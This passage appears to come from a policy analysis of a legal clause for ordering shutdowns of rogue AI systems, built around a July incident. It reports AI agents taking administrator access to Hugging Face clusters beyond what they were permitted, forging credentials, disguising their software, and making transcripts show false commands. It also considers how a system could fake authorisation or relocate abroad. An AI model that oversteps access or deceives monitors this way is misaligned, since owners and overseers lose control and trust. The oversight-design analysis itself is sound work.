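The agents first engaged in conduct listed for a shutdown on 12 July, when they gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's clusters. In practice, a judge could probably have ordered a shutdown by 15 July, when a hold that began on 13 July would have been about to expire. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours, so the evidence of a takeover by an AI system would have been strong. The government would have found it harder to show that the system would resume the attack, because Hugging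 Face had removed the intruder and was replacing the stolen credentials.

That shutdown would have kept the container and the storage account offline. It would not have reached the research model unless investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI. Even then, OpenAI would have had the chance to stop the model first, and a compulsory shutdown would have been lawful only if the company had refused or failed to do so. OpenAI did end all training and use of the model on 25 July.

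If nobody had called before 16 July, even a hold would have been doubtful, because by then the agents' last commands on Hugging Face's servers were about 72 hours old, the limit in (1)(a). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, so a government agency had some warning. The clause would work better if the FBI had to pass such reports to CISA at once.

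### How the clause could fail

**A false claim of authorisation.** An operator gains little by lying about permission, because the Director has to ask the computer's owner. Falsely promising to stop the system would be more useful, though the victim's logs would expose the lie because the commands would keep arriving. Subsection (1)(c) could add that a promise to stop counts for only one hour, but honest companies that are slow to act would then face holds too. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests five and a half hours after its first alert. Under a one-hour rule, a company in that position could have its research machines disconnected while its staff were still working out what was wrong.

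**A rogue system can imitate a lawful one.** The July agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's server accepted, and they stored their own software there under the name of a trusted package. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful faking, all of it small in scale. The agents had a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

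An agent like this might present officials with a convincing but fake contract for a penetration test. Officials would see that the clause had failed when nobody on the client's staff remembered hiring a tester, or when they lifted a hold and the attack resumed from the same machine. Subsection (2) could forbid the Director to rely on any record that the system could have written or altered. The Director would have to speak to a person at the client, using contact details from an independent source.

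This would delay real testers, especially at weekends. They could register each test and a contact in advance, but anyone who stole the register would learn which companies were expecting an attack and might ignore a real one. A telephone call would not help if officials called the wrong people. The software in the Modal container, for example, carried the name of a known research project, CyberGym. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its account on 30 July, because an unknown third party had set up the software and given it that name.

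**An official might use the power against a disfavoured company.** The clause would have blocked the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, because nobody alleged that a model had run commands on a stranger's computer. But the clause has a loophole when the computer belongs to the government. An agency in a dispute with its AI supplier could withdraw permission from the supplier's agent, leave it running, and then report its activity as an intrusion.

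Abuse would show up as a pattern, with one company facing holds for conduct that officials overlooked in its competitors. To make the pattern visible, the clause could require the Director to publish the recorded facts for every hold and every refused request within 30 days. It could also require a judge's approval before any hold based on a complaint from a federal agency. The approval requirement has little drawback, since the government can disconnect its own computers without this power. Publication has more serious drawbacks, because attackers would learn what officials can detect and some victims would keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

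**A system hosted abroad.** In this case, the American machines would stop sending commands and the same commands would start arriving from foreign addresses. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the British government raised a similar objection to a kill switch. But blocking the attacker's traffic can protect a hospital even if the attacker keeps running.

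Subsection (3) could therefore let the Director order American network providers to block traffic to and from the foreign machines for the length of the hold. Other customers who share those addresses would lose their connections too, and the system might move to new addresses within minutes. Allowing officials to enter the foreign machines would be more effective, but the host country could treat the operation as a violation of its sovereignty, and its defenders might be unable to tell the operation from the attack.
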